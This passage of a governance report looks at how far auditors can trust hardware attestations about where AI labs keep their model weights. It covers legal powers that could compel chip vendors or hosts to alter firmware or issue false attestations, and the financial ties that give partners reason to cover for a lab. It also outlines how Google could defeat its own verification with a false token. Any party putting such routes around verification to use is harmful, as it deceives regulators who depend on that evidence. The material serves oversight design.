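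The Act also doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt what it holds. The agreement that the United States and Britain concluded under it expressly creates no such duty, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* (2025). An operator that stores only encrypted weights can obey the warrant by handing over a file that can't be read without the key. Attested key release therefore protects the weights against this law, provided that the operator doesn't also run the key broker.

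Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate warrant for each one. The government issues directives to communications companies, which must give whatever assistance the collection needs and keep it secret. In 2024 Congress extended the law to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so it now covers more data-centre operators.

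The government may not target an American lab under Section 702, but it may target a French lab that rents servers from an American cloud operator. A government lawyer could argue that the operator must help collect what the French lab stores there, even by changing the operator's own software inside the virtual machine. The argument for making AMD sign something is much weaker, because selling processors is not a communications service. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran only to April 2026, so an auditor should check the current text.

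The All Writs Act of 1789 is the American power most likely to reach firmware and signing keys. It lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction, and it does not specify any kind of company, data or technology. In a 1977 case about the New York Telephone Company, the Supreme Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needed its help. An order must also support something the court can already do, such as carrying out a search warrant.

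In February 2016 the FBI used this Act to seek an order close to the kind that an auditor of custody claims should worry about. It had an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, and too many wrong guesses at the passcode might have erased the phone. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would switch off the erasure, accept guesses electronically and remove the delays between them. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. The order told Apple to tie the software to the phone's unique identifier, so that it would work only on that phone, and allowed Apple to do the work on its own premises.

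Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, warned that the government would come back with more phones, and argued that forcing a company to write code violated its freedom of speech. In the same month, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case. No appeal court settled the question, because in late March the FBI said an outside party had helped it open the San Bernardino phone, and the government dropped the order.

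An order to AMD like the one the government sought against Apple in the San Bernardino case would ask for firmware, tied to one processor's identifier, that copies out a virtual machine's memory. AMD's attestation reports list firmware version numbers but no firmware hash, so they might look the same before and after the change. But the order would have to rest on a warrant for the weights, and AMD could argue that it is less closely connected to a lab's server than Apple was to an iPhone. An order to deceive a foreign regulator would be even harder to justify, because showing an outsider a false attestation would not help a court carry out a search. The government filed the Apple request openly, but courts can also issue such orders under seal.

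### The British notice to Apple

Section 253 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the operator to keep or build the ability to comply with later warrants, but doesn't itself give the government any data. The obligations can cover the operator's equipment and the removal of encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. A notice can bind an operator outside the UK, and any operator that receives one must not reveal it without permission.

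The Act's definition of an operator is wide enough to include most cloud companies, and its duties about equipment could plausibly cover the firmware on their servers. The power to make operators remove encryption affects a custody claim less. If the lab encrypted the weights and holds the key, the operator has no encryption of its own to remove from the stored file. Memory encryption on the server is a harder case, because the operator switches it on. AMD and Intel could argue that selling processors doesn't make them telecommunications operators.

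According to EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, Apple received a notice in January 2025 that targeted its encrypted backup service for iCloud. The service's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the backups. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the next month instead of building a way in. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, by Privacy International, a campaign group that is also suing the government, describes the reported demand as covering iCloud users anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly reported that a tribunal document also described the demand as worldwide, and as covering all data that users store on iCloud, not only the protected backups. That document rested on "assumed facts", which a court accepts without deciding whether they are true.

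The government withdrew the demand in August 2025 under American pressure, JURIST reported. By October it had reportedly issued another, which EFF says covered only British users. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, reports that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025 and that Apple had brought a second by August 2026.

The government also tried to keep the litigation secret. At a hearing in March 2025, it asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, to withhold the names of the parties and even the fact that there was a claim. On 19 November 2026, three judges confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that they rejected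 the argument that admitting the notice's existence would harm national security. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the tribunal will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

Officials therefore refused for 22 months to confirm an order that the press had reported within weeks. The secret came out partly because millions of people could see the affected feature disappear. An order to a chip vendor might change nothing that a customer could see. In a statement that Martin quotes, the government said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. A similar duty could oblige Intel to store server root keys that it would otherwise discard. Intel's certificates would show the change only if Intel set the CachedKeys flag honestly.

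In both Apple cases, a government wanted data and pressed the company that controlled the data's protection. The cases are a precedent for compelling a company to help copy weights, but only an indirect one for compelling it to forge evidence about them, because neither involved a processor's attestation.

### Australia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers hardware more broadly than the British law. It applies to companies that make components for communications equipment likely to end up in Australia, and to companies that write or update software for online services with Australian users. It could cover AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and the large cloud operators. Officials can order a company to use an ability it already has or to build a new one. They can, for example, require it to install software or modify a service. Anyone who reveals an order without permission risks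 five years in prison.

The Act forbids orders that would build a "systemic weakness" into encryption, but a weakness aimed at a particular person's devices doesn't count as systemic. The Act might therefore allow an order to sign firmware for one lab's server, although it would forbid an order to put a backdoor in every chip.

The Australian text also comes closer than the American and British ones to addressing false attestation. Officials can ask a company to help conceal a covert operation, but the provision that allows this excludes false or misleading statements and dishonest conduct. A vendor ordered to sign a false report would have a strong argument for refusing. Its argument would be weaker if the order asked for altered firmware that left the report technically accurate.

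Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. The wording is general and does not distinguish stored data from signing keys, firmware or false certificates. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, and in 2019 China's premier, Li Keqiang, said the government would not ask companies to spy on other countries. Outsiders can't rely much on either assurance, because a Chinese company that wanted to refuse would have no independent court to turn to. The law matters most for chips from Chinese vendors and for data centres in China, although it also binds the Chinese employees of American vendors.

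### States as shareholders and rule-makers

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Congress had already approved. It got no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The shares give the government no way to reach Intel's signing keys, and foreign relying parties already had to consider its legal power over the company. But the stake gives an American regulator a conflict of interest, because refusing to accept Intel's attestations after a serious flaw would lower the value of its own government's shares.

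A government can influence a vendor without owning it, as events at NVIDIA showed in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of these reports connects the affair to NVIDIA's keys or firmware. But a board that reversed its decision about its chief executive within six days might also agree to a private government request involving a single certificate.

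Officials may also have considered a legal threat. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, says Pentagon leaders discussed using the act as leverage. The 1950 law lets the president direct private companies to produce for national needs, and one official suggested it could force NVIDIA to move more of its production to military projects. The account rests on three anonymous sources. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and another person said the board had not seen the discussions as a threat. The report illustrates the kind of pressure a vendor could face, but it is weak evidence that anyone applied it.

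The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version allows a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" mechanism or a physical one, such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have one year from enactment to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad.

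In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Technical feasibility is less of an obstacle than the industry claimed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a statement by Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could comply. He added that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. At the end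 of November, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to show US auditors which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Attestation certificates don't show where a processor is, so a location check could help the auditor of a custody claim confirm that the chips serving a model are in the building the auditor inspected. The same check would also let Washington see where a foreign government's computing power is. The present bill would let the United States locate a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would make each advanced processor verify a licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista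 que sí puede rastrear* (2026). If that became law, the licence issuer could stop a foreign lab's servers by declining to renew their licences.

China has already treated such features as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, but its announcement included no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and a few days later its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them.

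NVIDIA's denial is credible within its scope, for the same commercial reasons that make any general backdoor unlikely. But China can't check it without the chip's design, and it has the least reason to trust NVIDIA's word because it suspects that Washington stands behind the company. The denial also covered only remote access and control, not location reports like those NVIDIA has since begun to require from some customers.

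### Emergency powers and AI labs in 2026

Governments have put more open pressure on AI labs than on chip vendors. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses the ultimatum together with the Defense Production Act. Anthropic said it had asked to exclude two military uses of its models, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk.

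The courts gave Anthropic only partial relief. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, report that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes. A federal judge in California suspended one designation in March and struck it down in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

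On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order that was more closely related to custody. It required Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer, and the department lifted the restriction 18 days later. A similar order could also shut out a foreign auditor who needs to test the running system, even if the lab wants to cooperate.

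None of these measures required Anthropic to hand over its weights or falsify evidence about them, and all of them soon became public. For an auditor, they mainly show how quickly the government can change who may use a model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor should ask the lab whether any government has a say in its key broker's policy, and whether the lab would be free to reveal it.

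The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Enikos' Greek account of Politico's reporting. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration has not published its framework for new models, so outsiders can't tell whether it forbids sharing them with foreign governments.

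Operators also face political pressure over where they build. *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 20 November Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad. The threat was not a rule, but if companies heeded it, more weights would stay in buildings that foreign regulators have no power to enter.

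### One attestation, four relying parties

An attestation is useful to the extent that a false claim would produce a different attestation from a true one. A government that can pressure the chip vendor can remove that difference. The value of the evidence therefore depends on whether the relying party suspects that government of helping to fake it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an American lab attests that its server runs code that outsiders have reviewed, and that three officials each initially think there is a 20% chance that it runs something else. An honest server passes the check 99% of the time. A lab cheating alone would pass 5% of the time, and one cheating with the US government's help would pass 99% of the time.

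- The American regulator suspects only the lab. After a pass, the suspicion falls from 20% to (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.99), or about 1.2%.
- A British official thinks that a tenth of the suspected cheating would have Washington's help. The suspicion falls to about 3.5%, and more than two-thirds of what remains is the case with help.
- A Chinese official thinks that the lab would cheat only with Washington's help. A pass is equally likely either way, so the suspicion stays at 20%.

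Neither better chips nor replacing an Intel processor with one from AMD would change the Chinese official's answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, argues that making tampering detectable, as in nuclear inspections, is a more suitable standard than making it impossible. This is sensible for seals and server cases, but a vendor ordered to misuse its signing key could do so without opening a server, so an inspector would find every seal intact.

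Jurisdiction can also make evidence stronger. An American regulator with the right powers can order AMD to produce its sales records and can prosecute someone who lies about them. A British regulator can do the same to an operator in Britain but would need American help to do it to AMD. A government's power over a company gives people abroad a reason to distrust the company, but it also makes the company more accountable at home, provided that the regulator is independent of the agency that might give the secret order.

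Allied institutions already rely on American chips for sensitive purposes. Eisoldt and colleagues describe rules from gematik, a German certification body, that require confidential computing for electronic patient records so that the infrastructure provider can't see the records. This protects them from a curious administrator, but the rules would need a separate safeguard against an order from the US government.

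A private insurer is concerned more narrowly with whether it will have to pay a claim. It may care little about a secret government copy of the weights that never leads to one, and many cyber policies exclude some attacks by states. It should check whether its policy covers seizure or compelled disclosure. Insuring many labs that use the same vendor adds risk, because one stolen signing key could weaken the evidence behind all those policies at once.

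The table compares what an attestation adds for each party. The lab is American in the first two columns and Chinese in the last, so in the last column the Chinese government is the home regulator and the American regulator belongs to the rival state.

| Relying party | American vendor and operator | American vendor, British operator in Britain | Chinese vendor and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| American regulator | Strong against a lab acting alone; the regulator can demand records from both companies | Strong on the chip; the operator's records require British help | Close to worthless if Beijing might be helping the lab |
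| British government | Useful against a lab acting alone; weak where American interests differ, and Washington may delay access | Better, because Britain can inspect the building and question its staff; the keys remain American | Close to worthless if Beijing might be helping the lab |
| Chinese government | Close to worthless if Washington might be helping the lab | No better, since the keys remain American and Britain is an American ally | Strong against a lab acting alone; the government can demand records from both companies |
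| Private insurer | Useful evidence of care against theft; check the exclusions for state action | Similar, with two governments' orders to consider | Of little use unless the insurer can enforce its contract and check records in China |

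## Checking the ties between the lab and its vendors and hosts

A company might also help a lab deceive an auditor without a government order, because it expects to profit from the lab's success. The companies that host Anthropic's models and certify its chips now own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Most frontier labs have similar ties to the parties that sign their evidence, and some are the same company as their host.

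### Four degrees of separation

An auditor can place each supplier at one of four distances from the lab.

- **Ordinary customer.** The lab pays the usual prices, and the supplier would hardly notice if it left.
- **Major customer.** Losing the lab would hurt the supplier, but the lab can still leave. American accounting rules offer a test, since a listed company must disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue.
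- **Financial tie.** One company owns shares in the other, lends it money, guarantees its debts or shares its revenue. A purchase contract that binds the lab for many years also counts, because the supplier then depends on the lab's survival.
- **Same company.** The lab and the supplier have the same owner.

The 10% test misses many labs because a lab that rents GPUs from a cloud or buys them through a server maker doesn't appear as a customer in NVIDIA's accounts.

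A lab's ties have to be checked separately for each vendor and host. The lab can be an ordinary customer of Intel while its cloud host owns a tenth of the lab, and moving the weights to another cloud changes which ties matter. Suppliers can also have ties to each other. In September 2025 NVIDIA agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, so the signatures from a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs come from two companies with financial ties.

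### Anthropic, whose suppliers are its shareholders

Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because it had to publish them before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. Amazon also holds notes it can exchange for shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, points out that both companies also rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell competing AI.

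The chip vendors bought shares too. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC, which makes chips for both AMD and NVIDIA. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that NVIDIA bought $10 billion of the shares. At the offer price of $83, that is about 120 million shares, slightly less than 1% of the company. Intel was not among the buyers. On a server with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, an auditor therefore relies on roots from two companies that are now Anthropic shareholders.

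The shares sold privately carry no votes, and neither do Amazon's and Google's. The founders keep 50.1% of the voting power, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* explains. Voting power matters to whether Amazon controls Anthropic, but an auditor needs to know whether Amazon would do Anthropic a favour, and Amazon's financial stake is enough to give it a reason.

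The purchase contracts tie the companies together at least as closely as the shares do. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion fell due within a year of 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036. Sales through the cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If a regulator found Anthropic's custody claim false and stopped it from serving a model, its hosts could lose a customer, a product to sell and part of their investment at once.

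Some ties involve companies that don't appear in an attestation report. Broadcom helps Google develop its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Anthropic also uses. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on the contracts, that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips. The debt grows at 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Broadcom therefore helps develop the chips and is also a lender to Anthropic, which can repay the debt only if it does well.

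Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reported in July that Google had promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September. Exame's *O plano de US$ 200 bilhões do Google* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes the rest of the arrangement for Anthropic. Google sells TPUs to Broadcom, Broadcom passes them to a fund financed by outside investors, and the fund rents them to Anthropic. The first batch was about a million chips for $35 billion.

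In such a building, the landlord, the owner of the chips and the company with the root key may be three different firms. Google, which holds the root key, still has the most to lose if Anthropic fails, because the guarantee moves the landlord's loss to Google if the tenant stops paying. An auditor should therefore ask not only who runs the building, but also who owns the machines, who lent the money for them, and who pays if the lab can't.

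Anthropic's independence from its suppliers also depends on which hardware holds the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) lists Google TPUs, NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and Amazon's Trainium chips. When a model runs on Trainium, Amazon is the chip designer, the host and the largest outside shareholder on record. Banker.bg's *Anthropic разширява партньорството с Google и Broadcom за повече изчислителна мощност* (2026) reports Anthropic's April 2026 statement that Amazon remained its main cloud provider and training partner, so this arrangement may well be the most common.

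Anthropic also rents from a competitor. InterCapital, an investment firm, reported around June 2026 that Anthropic had leased the NVIDIA-based Colossus data centre for up to $45 billion, and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Colossus belongs to SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Because the notice period is short, Anthropic is a major customer of SpaceX but isn't bound to it for a decade. The two companies do share an investor, however. Google held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock in July 2026, according to a note in The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and it competes with both companies.

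### OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI has published less, since it isn't publicly traded. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft said it held about 27% of the company and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI has raised money since, so Microsoft's share has probably fallen. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $30 billion from NVIDIA and up to $50 billion from Amazon. DT Next's *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*, a *New York Times* report from April 2026, describes how the large technology companies generally invest in the labs, and the labs buy chips and computing power from them.

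With AMD, the labs could become part owners of the vendor. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million shares, about 10% of the company, for almost nothing. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. AMD made a similar agreement with Meta in February 2026. If both labs earned all their shares, two companies that an auditor might check would be among the largest shareholders of the company that certifies their processors. They wouldn't control AMD, but its managers would have to listen to them.

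xAI, Meta and Microsoft run models in data centres of their own, which makes the lab and the host the same company. All three buy most of their chips from outside vendors. Microsoft also designs accelerators for Azure, and Meta designs some of its own.

The table places the main arrangements on the scale. The ties to chip vendors cover only the vendors named.

| Lab and place | Tie to the host | Tie to the chip vendor | Date of the facts |
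|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on its own TPUs | Same company | Same company | November 2025 |
| Anthropic, on Trainium at AWS | Financial: Amazon owns 14.7% | Financial: Amazon again | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, on TPUs in Google's cloud | Financial: Google owns 13.7% | Financial: Google again, with Broadcom as a lender | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, on NVIDIA GPUs at Azure | Financial: Microsoft is a shareholder | Financial: NVIDIA is a shareholder | November 2026 |
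| Anthropic, at Colossus | Major customer of a rival's owner | Financial: NVIDIA | June and November 2026 |
| OpenAI, at Azure | Financial: Microsoft owned about 27% | Financial: NVIDIA is an investor, and AMD has promised shares to OpenAI | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| xAI, at Colossus | Same company | Financial: NVIDIA invested in xAI | January to June 2026 |
| Meta, in its own data centres | Same company | Financial with AMD; major customer of NVIDIA | February 2026 |
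| Microsoft's own models, at Azure | Same company | Major customer of AMD, Intel and NVIDIA | 2026 |

No row in the table lists an ordinary customer. A smaller lab that rents a few servers would be one, so its attestations would be better evidence, even if its engineers were less skilled.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google is the only lab in the table that also designs its chips, owns its data centres and runs its own root of trust. Its Private AI Compute system, launched in November 2025, is the fullest public example of one company filling all these roles. The system runs Gemini models on sensitive data from users' phones, such as messages and screen contents, and Google promises that nobody else, "including Google", can see a user's data. The Hacker News (2025) describes Apple's and Meta's private cloud services as similar.

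The system protects users' data, and Google makes no claims about weight custody for it. It is relevant because the user has to check the company that built everything, as a regulator would when Google makes a claim about its own servers.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and the outside review of the system describe the path of a request:

1. The phone's software contains a public key that Google fixed in advance. The phone encrypts the request so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. That private key is in Keystore, Google's internal key service.
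2. The request reaches a front-end server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.
3. The server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Google compares the attestation with internal reference values, and Borg Prime issues a signed token, valid for a limited time, if they match.
4. The server shows the token to Keystore, which then decrypts the phone's messages for it.
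5. The request passes through further servers to the TPUs that run the model. The TPU machines have no AMD enclave around the model. They rely on Google's own protections, and their attestation starts from Titan, Google's security chip, with keys installed at the factory.

Google therefore supplies the reference values, verifies the evidence and holds the keys. AMD vouches for the front-end processors, but its signature goes to Borg Prime, and the phone relies on Google's statement that the check succeeded. AMD's independence is of little use to an outsider because only Google, the party under suspicion, reads AMD's signature. A regulator who hears that a self-hosted lab uses AMD or Intel processors should ask who receives the reports. The decrypted request also ends up on the TPUs, and no company other than Google vouches for that hardware.

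### What the outside review could see

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that ten consultants, all working remotely, spent 100 person-days on it between April and September 2025. They spent 21 days on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography that connects phones to servers, 44 on selected components and 15 on preparing the public summary. The examination itself therefore took 85 days, or about four months of one person's work, for a system that can draw on Google's whole network.

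The review produced 11 findings. The consultants rated three medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium ones would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third was that someone who watched when a phone asked for permission and when a request arrived might work out who had sent the request. Google said the large number of users makes this difficult and that it was working on the two memory problems.

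The review's limits matter more for a custody claim than its findings. Anderson and colleagues did not examine the AMD-based platform, which was out of scope, or Google's implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between its servers. They lacked the access to test for themselves that a crash wouldn't write users' data to a file, so they watched over a screen share while Google crashed the programs. They gave more than 370 connections to other Google services what they call a light-touch review. They also worked remotely, so they could not inspect the buildings or chips.

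Google publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles requests, so an outsider can notice that a new version exists. The consultants found that outsiders couldn't go much further:

- An auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify that the running programs matched the ledger. Only Google and auditors whom it admits could do the check.
- Google's instructions didn't explain how to confirm that the keys signing the ledger's entries were the right ones, so a signature from an attacker's key would also have passed.
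- Some programs may depend on configuration files that the ledger doesn't cover, and a setting can change what a program does.

Google said in the same report that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence itself. This would help a regulator more than another review would, because the raw AMD reports lead to a root of trust that Google doesn't own, but it would help less with the TPUs.

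The review concludes that Google has strongly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". According to the consultants, Google could do it by having Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered front-end server that sends a copy of each request elsewhere. Each component has its own controls against insiders, so no single employee could arrange this. But an auditor who suspects the company itself can't rule it out from the evidence.

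Anderson and colleagues are only partly right to call this power unavoidable. A model must process readable data on some chip, and the chip's maker could always add a way to copy the data out. The known cryptographic alternatives, such as computing on encrypted data or splitting the work between independent companies, are far too slow for a modern model. So somebody has to trust the maker of the TPU, but it doesn't follow that the same company must also run the verifier, hold the keys and choose the reference values.

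Google already relies on outside companies for one part of the system. Requests reach Google through relays that Cloudflare and Fastly run, so that Google doesn't see which address a request came from. Google would need the relay company's help to link a request to a person by address. The consultants rated such cooperation as a separate, documented risk, and suggest that it would most likely take the form of a court order to both companies. Google could also use outside companies in other parts of the system.

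Apple's private cloud service divides the roles further. Google Cloud says the service now also runs on Google's machines, protected by Intel's and NVIDIA's technology as well as Google's Titan chip. Apple is responsible for the promise to users, Google owns the machines, and Intel and NVIDIA sign the attestations for the processors and GPUs. Apple also has a reason to check on Google, because it would be embarrassed if Google cheated. Google's own Gemini service has no outside tenant with that reason to check.

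### Why self-hosting falls outside the vendors' guarantees

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA promise tenants that the host can't read their data, provided nobody physically attacks the hardware. When a lab is its own host, there is no separate tenant to protect. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each control both the virtual machine that holds the weights and the server it runs on. If such a lab opens one of its servers and extracts the signing key, the vendor hasn't broken its guarantee to anyone and doesn't owe the regulator an explanation.

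Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists what a dishonest employee with a reason to be in the data centre might do: freeze a memory module and read it elsewhere, plug a malicious device into a server, attach a debugging tool to the motherboard or install altered firmware. Google designs its motherboards with these attacks in mind and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions.

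Those measures protect the company from its employees, but the people who approve an action, design the board and write the firmware all report to the same management.

A self-hosted lab also has no landlord whose entry logs, delivery notes and machine inventories could contradict its own.

### What a partner stands to gain by looking away

A vendor or host can help a lab without forging a signature. The processor signs reports automatically, but people at the vendor and the host make the decisions around it, and those are easier to influence. A vendor can be slow to declare a flawed firmware version unsafe. A host decides how long to keep camera footage and whether to investigate an odd visit to a server room. Either may have to answer an auditor's questions about which machines it sold or assigned to the lab. A small deliberate delay or vague answer would be hard to tell from ordinary slowness.

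The shares change the size of the temptation. By Asianet Newsable's count, each dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon and $1.8 billion to Google. For the shares that NVIDIA bought in November, it would be about $120 million. Suppose that a failed custody audit would knock $10 off the price, and that exposure as an accomplice would cost any of these companies $50 billion. Both numbers are invented. Helping the lab would then pay whenever the chance of exposure was below:

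- $19 billion ÷ $50 billion = 38% for Amazon
- $18 billion ÷ $50 billion = 36% for Google
- $1.2 billion ÷ $50 billion = 2.4% for NVIDIA

If Intel held no shares in Anthropic, it would gain nothing from the price. The calculation makes Amazon and Google look worse than it should, because their shares in Anthropic would also fall if the deception came out. It also leaves out the years of rent they would protect. But the ranking follows the size of the holdings and would not change under most changes to the numbers.

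Under American rules, an accounting firm may not audit a company in which it owns shares. By that standard, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD could not audit Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because a chip vendor mainly sells hardware, not judgement. But it applies well to the vendor's discretionary decisions, and even better to a verification service that the vendor or host runs.

### What a vendor that serves rivals stands to lose

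A vendor that sells to every lab has reasons to treat them equally. OpenAI, Meta and xAI all keep valuable weights on NVIDIA's GPUs. If they learned that NVIDIA had bent a rule for Anthropic, they would wonder what it might do with their secrets, and some have the money to design chips or buy them elsewhere. Rivals also have a reason to look for violations, since a lab that spends heavily to comply with a rule would like to know whether a competitor got a false pass.

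NVIDIA's holdings in several labs support this argument, because a favour to one lab reduces the value of NVIDIA's shares in another. But these holdings might also lead NVIDIA to be lenient towards the whole industry, since a rule that took many models offline would reduce demand for GPUs whichever lab broke it. Rival labs would have less reason to complain about leniency that benefited them all, and would be unlikely to expose it to an auditor.

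A host that competes with its tenant has less reason to lie for it but more reason to steal from it. SpaceX has little reason to lie for Anthropic, because xAI would gain from Anthropic's embarrassment, but it has more reason than a neutral cloud to want a copy of the weights. Google's position is mixed, because it competes with Anthropic's models and owns part of Anthropic. An auditor should therefore record separately the risk that each host would help the lab deceive outsiders and the risk that it would take the weights for itself. A close tie usually raises the first risk and lowers the second.

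### The evidence on partners

Nobody has publicly shown that a cloud operator or chip vendor covered for a lab in which it had a stake. This is weak reassurance, because few outsiders have been in a position to find out.

Competition authorities have examined several of these partnerships. The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the labs or their revenue, rights to be consulted, some control and exclusivity rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' clouds. The report is good evidence that the ties go beyond buying and selling, but the staff didn't examine security evidence or whether a partner would hide a lab's misconduct.

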